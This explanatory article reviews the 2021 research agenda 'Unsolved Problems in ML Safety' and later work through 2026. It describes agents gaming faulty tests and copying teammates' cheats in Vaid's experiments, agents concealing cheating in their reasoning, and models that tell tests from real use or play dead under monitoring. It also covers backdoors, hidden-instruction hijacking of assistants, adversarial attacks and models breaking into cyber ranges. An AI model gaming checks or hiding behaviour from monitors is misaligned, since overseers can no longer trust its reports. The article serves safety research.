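# "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021): the paper, its case to researchers and its influence

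## What the paper is and how it defines safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is a research agenda about the dangers of machine learning (ML), the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt posted it online in September 2021. They list twelve problems for other researchers to work on, with reasons why each one matters and suggestions for where to start, but report no new experiments. The problems fall into four areas: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment (building models that safely pursue human values) and systemic safety (using ML to reduce dangers in the setting where ML systems operate, such as cyberattacks).

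In 2021 Hendrycks was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, where Steinhardt was a professor. Steinhardt and Dawn Song were his doctoral advisers, according to Hendrycks (2023), *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a short summary with the same title as the paper. Hendrycks is now at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2022, and is a co-author of Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #79*, an August issue of its newsletter. In November 2026 he called for a pause on training the most advanced models, according to Constantin (2026), *DealBook AGI panel*. Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models, in 2024 while on the Berkeley faculty. Carlini, who was at Google in 2021, was known for breaking other people's defences against manipulated inputs. He moved to Anthropic in 2025. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI,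 left it for Anthropic in 2024 and joined the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

### The 2016 predecessor

Schulman and Steinhardt had already co-written a similar agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which described five problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once. It dealt with accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced the paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion of AI risk "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei and colleagues instead considered how an office-cleaning robot could go wrong.

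"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) groups its five problems by where the design fails. The designer may write down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The designer may have a good objective that is impractical to check often (scalable oversight). Or the objective may be right, but the system may still do damage while learning (safe exploration) or after moving to an unfamiliar setting (distributional shift).

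Hendrycks and his co-authors described their own list as a revised and expanded collection, written with five years of hindsight. They traced the lineage only loosely, noting that robustness and parts of alignment extend the earlier themes. Problem by problem, the correspondence looks roughly like this:

| Problem in 2016 | How the cleaning robot fails | Nearest place in the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
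| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | "Unintended consequences", under alignment |
| Reward hacking | Disables its own vision so that it finds no mess | "Proxy gaming", under alignment |
| Scalable oversight | Throws out a stray phone because it cannot ask about every object | No heading; partly in proposals for verifying statements that people cannot check quickly |
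| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet | No heading; partly in proposals for cautious agents that obey constraints |
| Distributional shift | Applies its office habits on a factory floor | Robustness, with some overlap with anomaly detection |

The 2021 agenda adds more than it drops. Amodei and colleagues had named security, abuse and transparency as related topics but left them outside their five problems. The 2021 agenda includes all three, with deliberate attacks under robustness and the detection of misuse and hidden functions under monitoring. It also adds systemic safety, which had no counterpart among the five. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise describes the later agenda as wider in scope because it includes monitoring and systemic effects.

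GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was part of the reason for the change. Amodei and colleagues had concentrated on supervised learning and on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. In their account, an accident begins when a designer has a particular task in mind and gets a system that does something else. GPT-3 doesn't fit that account well, because its larger versions could do arithmetic although nobody had explicitly trained them to. Users of another model of the period, which linked images and text, found only after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures much better. Because developers may not know what a model can do, the 2021 paper treats finding out as a safety problem of its own.

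Soon after the paper appeared, Hendrycks described how he had prepared it in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI alignment. He had begun brainstorming its contents five years earlier, at about the time of *Concrete Problems*. After GPT-3 arrived, he took around a year to reorient. He thought the document would have been "far more confused" if he had written it in the autumn of 2020. He also noticed that some once-popular approaches had become neglected, among them inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. *Concrete Problems* had discussed versions of it in several places.

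This is one author's recollection, but the paper's contents support it, since the section on unexpected capabilities relies on GPT-3 and its contemporaries. The same author also explains why the list is so broad. Well-informed reviewers disagreed about the alignment section, and some considered problems unimportant that others thought were the most critical, so the authors tried to include most research directions.

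### Five versions and a change of name

The authors posted *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* on 28 September 2021 and revised it four times: on 30 October and 25 December of that year, and on 29 April and 16 June 2022. (Some later works therefore date it to 2022.)

The most important revision for a reader today is the renaming of the fourth area from "External Safety" in the 2021 version to "Systemic Safety" in the final one. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that External Safety could also be thought of as technical research for reducing governance risks. The one-line description of alignment also changed, from "steering ML systems" to "reducing inherent model hazards". After these edits, the abstract describes all four areas in terms of hazards. Robustness research aims to withstand them, monitoring to identify them, alignment to reduce those inherent in the model, and systemic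 safety to reduce those around it. This vocabulary comes from safety engineering, and the appendix uses it in a small formula.

### The definition and its selection rule

Hendrycks and colleagues define ML safety as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail ...". That emphasis narrows a definition that would otherwise cover almost any useful ML research. Long-term risks are those that future, more powerful systems may bring. Long-tail risks come from rare, extreme events. The appendix gives the example of the 1987 stock market crash, when a few people saw that something of the kind was possible and nearly everyone else had no idea. The authors support work on privacy, fairness, ethics and AI policy, but leave it to other agendas.

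"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" favours safety problems where greater capability can be expected to make systems less safe, or which are likely to get harder during the 2020s for some other reason. The reasoning is that if a problem shrinks whenever models improve, commercial progress will solve it, and a separate field of safety research adds little.

Reading handwritten digits is a standard exercise for beginners in machine learning. Better models removed nearly all the errors on normal digits, but Hendrycks pointed out in 2021 that there was still no reliable classifier for *atypical* ones. The remaining problem was robustness, and accuracy on the usual test did not reveal it. Proxy gaming, where a system scores well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while failing the goal, fits the rule more directly, because the harder an optimiser searches, the more likely it is to find a flaw in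 the measure. Hidden capabilities also fit, because new ones appear as models grow.

Applying the rule requires a forecast, however, and for some of the twelve problems the forecast could go either way. The goal of value learning is to build models that understand what people care about, and a model that has read more text may well understand this better without any special effort. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" replies, in effect, that understanding is only half of the task. It compares such a model to a sociopath, who can be intelligent and morally aware without acting morally. That is a reasonable argument for working on conduct, but it does less to show that value learning itself gets harder with scale. The forecast for cybersecurity is also mixed, because a model that writes code well can help both attackers and defenders. The paper warns that attackers might gain the upper hand, but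 calls the severity of the risk speculative.

### Risk as a product of three factors

The appendix separates two words that people often use interchangeably. A hazard is a factor that has the potential to cause harm. Risk also depends on how common the hazard is, how much contact people or systems have with it, and how badly it hurts them:

risk = prevalence of the hazard × exposure to it × harm it does

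The authors use a wet floor as their example. A fan dries the floor sooner, so there are fewer wet floors, which they class as systemic safety. A warning sign keeps people off the floor, which lowers exposure and corresponds to monitoring. A young adult who slips is likely to get up unhurt, while an elderly person might break a hip, and this difference in vulnerability corresponds to robustness. The authors give no wet-floor example for alignment and say only that it makes systems inherently less hazardous, but a mop that leaves less water behind would fit. On this reading, alignment and systemic safety both reduce the prevalence of hazards, alignment for those that start inside the model and systemic safety for those that start around it.

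An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Suppose a company receives 10,000 documents a month, and 1% of them carry hidden instructions meant to hijack its AI assistant. The assistant opens half of these, and each one it opens costs the company $200 on average. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $200, or $10,000 a month. If the company adds a monitor that screens documents, so that the assistant opens only a tenth of the dangerous ones, the loss falls to $2,000. Training that makes the assistant more robust halves the average damage, leaving $1,000. Better email security halves the number of planted documents, leaving $500. Together, the three measures cut the loss by 95%. Alignment would contribute little here, because the hazard comes from outside the assistant. It would matter more if the assistant tended to cut corners.

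The formula works better for sorting safety measures than for calculating danger, because real cases are seldom as tidy as the multiplication. An average of $200 can describe a thousand incidents at $200 each, or one at $200,000 and 999 that cost nothing, and the definition's emphasis on long tails is a warning about the second pattern. Lowering one factor can also raise another, since a company that trusts its monitor may let the assistant open far more documents. And a hazard that nobody has yet identified, which the appendix calls an "unknown unknown", has no known prevalence to put into the formula.

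The authors borrow from a US Department of Defense risk framework to separate risks to an individual ML system, to the organisation that operates it and to society's institutions. They add a fourth category for future versions of all three. Because these categories extend beyond the model itself, a reliable model run by a careless operator still counts as a safety problem.

### Layers of Swiss cheese

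"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses the Swiss cheese model from the study of accidents to argue that the field needs all four areas. Each layer of defence is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the hazards it misses. A hazard does harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice. Success in one area still leaves weaknesses in the others. For example, even with a well-chosen objective, a model may pursue the wrong goal after an extreme event, or an attacker may take over the software it runs on.

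If each of four layers misses 10% of hazards and the layers fail independently, 1 in 10,000 hazards gets through all four (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Independence here means that a hazard that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If all four layers miss the same hazards instead, 1 in 10 gets through, and three of the layers add no protection. Even a small overlap makes a large difference. Suppose that 1% of hazards defeat every layer and that the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer still misses 10% overall, about 1 in 100 hazards gets through, a hundred times as many as with full independence.

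In ML, there are good reasons to expect defences to share flaws with the systems they protect. Many defences are themselves trained models, and Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that such safety checks can fail silently on data unlike their training data. An input strange enough to confuse a model may therefore also confuse the detector monitoring it. Developers also increasingly build many models on top of one, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that a single compromised original could spread a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) to all of them. A monitor built on the same original as the system it monitors may have the same backdoor.

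Attackers make matters worse because they look for the place where the holes in the defences line up. A capable model that has learned to hide its behaviour could do the same. The 2021 paper gives a precedent from much simpler software, an evolution experiment in which digital organisms evolved to detect when they were being monitored and to "play dead" until the monitoring ended.

The authors call the Swiss cheese picture highly simplified and the four areas "interconnected and interdependent". For instance, anomaly detection helps to catch proxy gaming, and a learned objective resists gaming only if it is robust to an optimiser that searches for its errors. Progress in one area therefore strengthens the others, but a failure in one can also spread to the others. To estimate how much protection a second layer adds, a developer would have to test it on the hazards that got past the first,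 because testing it on hazards in general could greatly overstate that protection.

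## The four problem areas and what each asks researchers to do

The appendix to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* lists twelve problems and rates the importance, neglectedness and tractability of each with one to three dots. The table shows the dots as numbers.

| Area | Problem | What it asks for | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Black swans and tail risks | Systems that keep working through rare, extreme events | 2 | 2 | 2 |
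| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | Models that withstand deliberately deceptive inputs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | Warnings about unfamiliar inputs and new kinds of misuse | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Monitoring | Representative outputs | Honest answers and realistic levels of confidence | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Hidden model functionality | Ways to find backdoors and unexpected capabilities | 3 | 2 | 2 |
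| Alignment | Value learning | Models of things people care about but can't easily measure | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Translating values to action | Agents that act on those values | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Alignment | Proxy gaming | Objectives that hold up when a system optimises them hard | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value clarification | Systems that help people find mistakes in their stated goals | 2 | 3 | 1 |
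| Alignment | Unintended consequences | Cautious agents that avoid irreversible side effects | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | ML for cybersecurity | Tools that detect attacks and repair insecure code | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | Informed decision making | Forecasts and advice for leaders in a crisis | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Importance measures how much substantial progress on a problem would reduce risk. One dot means that such progress would lower the risk of catastrophes, two dots mean that it would directly lower the risk of potential *permanent* catastrophes, and three dots mean that it would directly lower the risk of the more plausible permanent catastrophes. Every problem on the list got at least two dots.

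A problem gets one dot for neglectedness if it is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, two if it or closely related problems get some attention there, and three if few papers on it appear there. It gets one dot for tractability if a large research effort would probably achieve little for now, because researchers lack the right concepts or the work needs far more advanced models. Two dots mean that the authors expect steady progress, and three mean that easy gains are available.

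The authors call the ratings a rough sketch and don't add them up. In total, anomaly detection and ML for cybersecurity rank first, with eight dots out of nine each, and adversarial robustness ranks last with five. Hendrycks had been publishing on anomaly detection since 2017, while adversarial robustness was Carlini's speciality. The ratings are meant to show where one more researcher would help most, so they would become outdated if everybody followed them. The authors also think that a newcomer may do better on a popular problem with clear next steps than on a neglected one where the concepts are missing.

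### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model fail. In the version that researchers study most, the attacker starts with an input x, such as a photograph, whose correct label is y. The attacker then looks for the small change δ that makes the model's loss L, a number that is high when the model is wrong, as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

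Here f is the model, ε is the limit on the size of the change, and p determines how that size is measured. With p = ∞, no single pixel may change by more than ε. With p = 2, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. A simple model might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and sum the results to get a score. If the weights have an average size of 0.1, and the attacker moves every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the score goes up by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 10. That may be enough to change the label, although no pixel looks different. Neural networks are more complicated, but they often behave similarly close to any given input.

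*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* advised researchers not to focus too heavily on attacks limited to a small change, ε. The limit stands in for the idea that a person wouldn't notice the change, but many attackers don't care about that. Malware has to get past a detector, but it doesn't have to look almost identical to a harmless program. Someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the image or distort it in a new way. The authors therefore asked for more work on visible changes and on attacks the defender hasn't seen before. They considered defence against unforeseen attacks fairly neglected, though the wider field was crowded.

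"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also calls for more realistic assumptions about what attackers and defenders can do. Many attacks in the literature require full access to the network, but an outsider may only be able to send inputs and see the outputs. If the attacker can send only a few inputs, a practical defence may be possible. Defenders also have advantages that researchers had barely used. For example, a self-driving car has several cameras, and a manipulated image may not be consistent across all of them. Another option is a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit will alter the model's answer. However, the guarantee covers only changes within that limit, so an attacker may still succeed with other changes.

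In 2026 developers still have no defence that reliably stops a determined attacker, so they train their models to resist attacks and also use filters and monitoring.

The other robustness problem is handling unusual situations that no attacker has caused. For example, a stop sign can be hard to handle if it is printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. The authors thought the two problems might eventually merge, since a system built to withstand the worst an attacker can do may also cope better with unusual situations.

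### Emergent hazardous capabilities

"Hidden model functionality" covers planted backdoors and unintended capabilities. The usual measurements may not reveal an unintended capability. In one case the paper cites, a model's performance on new examples rose from chance to perfect while its training loss stayed steady.

The authors suggested that large research groups start scanning their models for many capabilities, including ones that nobody had yet observed. They proposed a "continually evolving testbed", a set of screening tests that researchers keep updating as models change. The tests might check whether a model can run malicious code supplied by a user or write convincing but false text on any topic. More ambitiously, the authors proposed using a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to predict its capabilities, which might uncover abilities that ordinary requests don't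 bring out.

The authors also suggested testing detection methods by planting hidden functions in models. Suppose researchers plant a hidden behaviour in 50 models and leave another 50 alone, and a detector flags 45 of the first group and 5 of the second. It catches 90% of the planted behaviours and raises a false alarm on 10% of the clean models. Without the planted cases, researchers couldn't tell whether a detector that found nothing was working. The 90% applies only to the kind of behaviour they planted, and one that arose by itself in training could be harder to find.

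Of today's tests, those in cybersecurity come closest to the proposed testbed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, lets models attack simulated company networks known as cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a small, weakly defended range, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute then built harder ranges.

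Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the hardest test, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the country's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its medians were $429 and 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive.

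The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. A company therefore can't use the test to estimate how likely somebody with the public version is to break into its systems. The test does show what the model can do, which is what the 2021 paper said developers should ask.

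Earlier ranges contained a planted weak path, so the testers knew a way in existed. Zero Energy had no planted path, which made it more realistic but also made failure harder to interpret. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been the only model to try, nobody could have known whether the model was too weak or the network was secure.

The result also shows why a testbed has to keep evolving, because a range that one model beats every time can't measure improvement in the next. Tasks of graded difficulty stay useful for longer. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate on one set of tasks was 63% on easy tasks, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30% against 15% on medium ones, and 39% against 17% on hard ones. Neither model solved an "elite" task. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the human labels are an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

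Two parts of the 2021 proposal remain difficult. The authors wanted to find abilities that nobody had thought of, but a cyber range tests for one that people already had in mind. They also feared that some models might come to behave differently under observation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A successful break-in still shows that a model has the capability, but a failed one is much less reassuring because the model may have behaved differently during the test.

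### Proxy gaming

The paper describes an agent that was supposed to learn to win races in a boat-racing game. It got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and crashing into other boats.

The proxy there was the game's score. In many modern systems it is a neural network that has learned to predict which outputs people will approve of. Like any learned model, it makes errors. Suppose that it scores three possible answers to a medical question:

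| Answer | True value | Learned reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 8 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Partly correct, admits a gap | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Confident and invented | 1 | 9 | +8 |

If the system considers only the first two answers, it chooses the correct one, and the small error does no damage. If it searches more widely and finds the third, it chooses that one instead, and the true value falls from 8 to 1. Picking an answer at random would have given an average true value of 5.

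The optimiser selects answers with a high reward, whether they are good or merely overrated. The more answers it searches through, the more likely it is to find one that the reward model badly overrates. A reward model can therefore be accurate on nearly all ordinary answers and still be a poor target, because its average error tells us little about its error on the highest-scoring answer.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* treats proxy gaming partly as a robustness problem. An optimiser searches for an output that a reward model gets wrong, much as an attacker searches for an input that a classifier gets wrong. The appendix's table of hazards has the same two entries for both problems: known unknowns and "adversaries & deception". The optimiser may be harder to defend against because it isn't limited to small changes. The authors asked researchers to test learned rewards regularly for loopholes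 and to build monitors that could spot deception.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on what happens when agents can see one another gaming a proxy. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to use any special trick to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

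Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

Seeing a successful cheat had a much larger effect. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and no labels on anybody's work, the share of cheaters rose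 from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or the record may simply give a working method to agents that had none. Both probably contribute, because changing only the label made a large difference, but many agents still copied rejected cheats. The habit didn't always last. On a second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

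The sample size is a little misleading because one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accounts for about four-fifths of the agents, and an agent that worked for several rounds counts once for each. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view.

These experiments show that a known flaw in a proxy can spread among models whose weights never change, which the 2021 paper didn't anticipate. They don't show an optimiser discovering a flaw through long search, because no training took place. The reviewer caught nearly every cheat without stopping the copying, which suggests that a good monitor is no substitute for a good proxy. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Using a monitor's verdict in training is also risky, because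 the verdict becomes another proxy. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which agents trained this way kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

### Machine learning for cybersecurity

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" includes cybersecurity partly because ML systems run on ordinary software, which attackers could exploit to control a model or steal one that its owner meant to keep private. The authors also expected ML to make hacking easier. If attackers had many nearly free options, defenders might no longer be able to make attacks too expensive to attempt.

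They therefore asked for research on "clearly defensive" techniques. A program that repairs weaknesses in code mostly helps the code's owner, whereas one that only finds them is useful to whoever runs it first. Their suggestions include detecting intruders, noticing when software sends data it shouldn't, predicting the next phase of an attack, and building models that fix security flaws as well as flag them. This problem was the only one of the twelve to get three dots for both neglectedness and tractability. Few people in ML were working on it, and the authors thought a large effort would bring quick progress.

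*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was right about tractability. On one academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models went from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company's models found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software over six months. But confirming them still took people's time, and its staff had been able to review only about 6,000.

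Formal verification is a way around part of this bottleneck. It means proving mathematically that a program has a given property, in a form that a computer can check line by line. People still have to decide what to prove, but they don't have to read the proof. The method used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 agenda, was among the researchers.

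The team started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Fuzz tests can find bugs but can't show that none are left. Software turned the existing tests into precise mathematical statements, and Claude then proved that the program wouldn't fail on *any* input up to a certain size. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing missed and prepared fixes for them, which is close to the automatic patching hoped for in the 2021 paper.

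The guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. They cover 239 entry points (the places where a test feeds data into a library) and inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They also assume that the processor and operating system behave as in the team's mathematical model. A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing, such as showing a private file to the wrong user. Ruling that out requires a statement of what the program *should* do, which is harder to write. The team did this in at least one case, proving that the Linux kernel's version of a common compression method follows the method's published standard.

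The paper's three-dot rating for neglectedness is out of date, now that AI companies and governments work on the problem directly. It is less clear whether defenders are ahead. A proof protects one piece of software once its users install the verified version. Every flaw found in other software has to be reviewed and fixed, and users have to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one flaw that hasn't been through this process.

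## How the paper made its case to machine-learning researchers

The introduction to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives three reasons to work on safety now: engineers make the most important decisions early, the usual software safety methods work badly on ML, and companies and regulators tend to act late. None of these reasons depends on anyone ever building a superhuman AI.

### Starting early

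The authors take their main figure from a 1984 report on aircraft safety for the US Department of Defense, in which F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller estimated that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in its development. Unsafe choices are hard to undo later because so much else depends on them. The internet, for instance, began as an academic tool and was not designed to be secure. After decades of patches, its defences are complicated and still incomplete.

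The 75% figure fits ML only loosely. An aircraft maker can't easily move the wings once production has started, but an AI company can retrain its model. Frola and Miller were also describing the early life of a single system, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors were discussing a whole research field, and nobody could be sure in 2021 how far along it was. The internet is a better comparison, because its problems came from shared practices that others built on. ML also has shared practices, such as training models on material from the open web, so anybody who uploads a few poisoned images or sentences may be able to plant a backdoor in future models.

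The authors add that it takes time to find out whether a safety method works. In the nineteenth century Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and years passed before somebody found the flaw. Carlini has repeatedly broken published defences, which would have been a more relevant example for machine-learning researchers. This argument is more convincing than the percentage, although a field can shorten the wait by having more people attack each new method.

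### Why software methods fall short

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, usually in separate modules, so they can often trace a fault to a few lines and patch them. A neural network's behaviour comes from a huge set of learned numbers, so a fault may have no single location, and retraining to remove it can change other behaviour. Developers also train and test networks on individual cases, which tells them little about the cases they didn't try.

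A statistical rule of thumb is that if a model gets through n test cases without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, it might still fail once in every 1,000 uses, which would mean 10,000 failures a day for a service with 10 million daily uses. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is unlikely for rare events and deliberate attacks.

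Large conventional programs have some of the same problems, so the difference is partly one of degree. The authors claim only that ML can't rely exclusively on older engineering, and they borrow plenty from it, including the risk formula and the Swiss cheese model. Methods that work on the code itself are the hardest to apply to ML. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries concern conventional programs, where "doesn't crash" has a precise meaning, but nobody has defined "doesn't deceive its user" precisely enough to prove it about a network.

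### The Boeing 737 MAX

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses Boeing's 737 MAX as an example of how competition can harm safety. According to the paper, Boeing pressured inspectors and made unsafe design choices to keep pace with its rivals. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Regulators usually write strong rules only after a disaster like this, and in ML, lobbying or the fear of falling behind other countries could delay those rules further.

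The Boeing crashes are good evidence that regulation can fail under commercial pressure, because aviation already had inspectors and detailed rules. They are weaker evidence that more research is the remedy, because by the authors' own account Boeing knew how to build a safe aircraft but took shortcuts. The authors answer that research makes safety cheaper, so companies have less reason to skip it, and gives regulators ready-made methods they can require.

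Events since then support the diagnosis better than the remedy. The 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's *AI Index report* describes governance frameworks and evaluation methods as struggling to keep up with the technology. Regulators do adopt tools that researchers offer, but sometimes before anybody knows whether the tools work. For example, policymakers in the EU, the White House and the G7 have taken up the idea of watermarking AI-generated content, but according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* it is unclear whether current methods can achieve what they want.

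### Familiar examples

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" introduces many of its stranger worries through events that readers already know. It uses Volkswagen, which built cars that evaded emissions monitoring, to introduce the idea that a model might hide its behaviour from a monitor. It warns about extreme events and feedback loops with the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading systems wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. It illustrates proxy gaming with the story of a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

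A table in the appendix links each of the paper's twelve problems to both present and future risks. Nine have a tick for risks to today's individual ML systems, eight for risks to the organisations that operate them and five for risks to society's institutions. Every problem has a tick for future risks and at least one for present risks, so a researcher who cares only about current harms can pick any of them. But the ticks record the authors' judgement and don't show how large the risks are, and the "future" column can't help anyone choose between problems because every row has a tick.

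### Leaving out "AGI"

Hendrycks explained the strategy in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter. To avoid alienating readers, he and his co-authors didn't write about "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work). They also left existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential) implicit, or wrote "permanent catastrophe" instead. He thought research exclusively about AGI was "a nonstarter" for most academics.

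He thought the problems needed thousands of researchers, far more than he could expect from effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good that had supplied many of the people worried about AI. He wanted over a third of the ML research community to work on safety. Arguments from alignment philosophy wouldn't bring them in, so he would offer interesting problems and try to make solving them prestigious. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later followed this plan by offering workshop prizes. He also thought a community that ignored existing risks would be harder to interest in unfamiliar ones. He told alignment researchers to stop sneering at work on adversarial examples and to welcome talented people who didn't post on their forums.

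According to the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, many ML researchers don't seriously consider literal extinction as an outcome, even if they give it a probability in surveys, so more empirical arguments would suit them better. This is informed opinion rather than measurement, but it matches Hendrycks's guess.

In the newsletter he also went through the twelve problems and spelled out how each bears on existential risk:

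- Honest models would help to prevent a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating.
- Value clarification matters because people might build their present moral mistakes into powerful systems and then be unable to correct them.
- Better cybersecurity would make it harder to steal and spread advanced models, which he thought might be worse than spreading nuclear weapons.

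Alignment researchers worry about "inner optimisation", where a trained system comes to pursue goals other than those its developers chose. He also admitted that he chose to introduce this problem through systems theory and the tendency of a system's parts to put their own goals first, because he expected that to persuade more people.

The paper includes long-term speculation. Its definition of ML safety covers long-term risks, and the authors call their proposals for improving leaders' decisions "a speculative approach". They also mention self-preservation and power-seeking as goals that might emerge in a model. But they leave out the vocabulary of extinction and any extended argument about it.

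The publicity followed the same pattern. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) previewed robustness, monitoring and alignment for a general AI audience but left out the fourth area, which includes the openly speculative part. Hendrycks's 2023 summary of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute opens with the 737 MAX and does not mention extinction. It came out two days before CAIS published its statement on extinction risk.

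Critch and Krueger (2020) were franker in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, putting existential risk in their title and describing themselves as "upfront" about it. They too thought that many of the relevant principles had present-day counterparts in safety and ethics. When Hendrycks and his co-authors discussed this agenda a year later, they called it an extensive commentary on safety research that dealt with multiple stakeholders, and used the word "existential" only in the reference list.

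### The open versions of 2022

In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, a Yale undergraduate, published *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a sequence of forum posts for people already concerned about existential risk. In the fifth post, they wrote that much of the 2021 paper's academic audience wouldn't have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. They then went through the paper's agenda again, this time including the motives, and listed criticisms of each problem.

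The most important addition was power-averseness, research on models that avoid gaining more power than a task needs. The 2021 paper had mentioned power-seeking only in passing. One proposal is to have a separate model predict how much power a task requires before an agent begins, and another is to penalise the agent for acquiring more. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that militaries might not want such a system unless their rivals had agreed to the same limits. They also gave transparency, the study of how models work inside, its own heading, and expanded the work on values into "moral decision-making". One idea is an automated "moral parliament", in which parts of a system represent different ethical views and refer uncertain cases to people.

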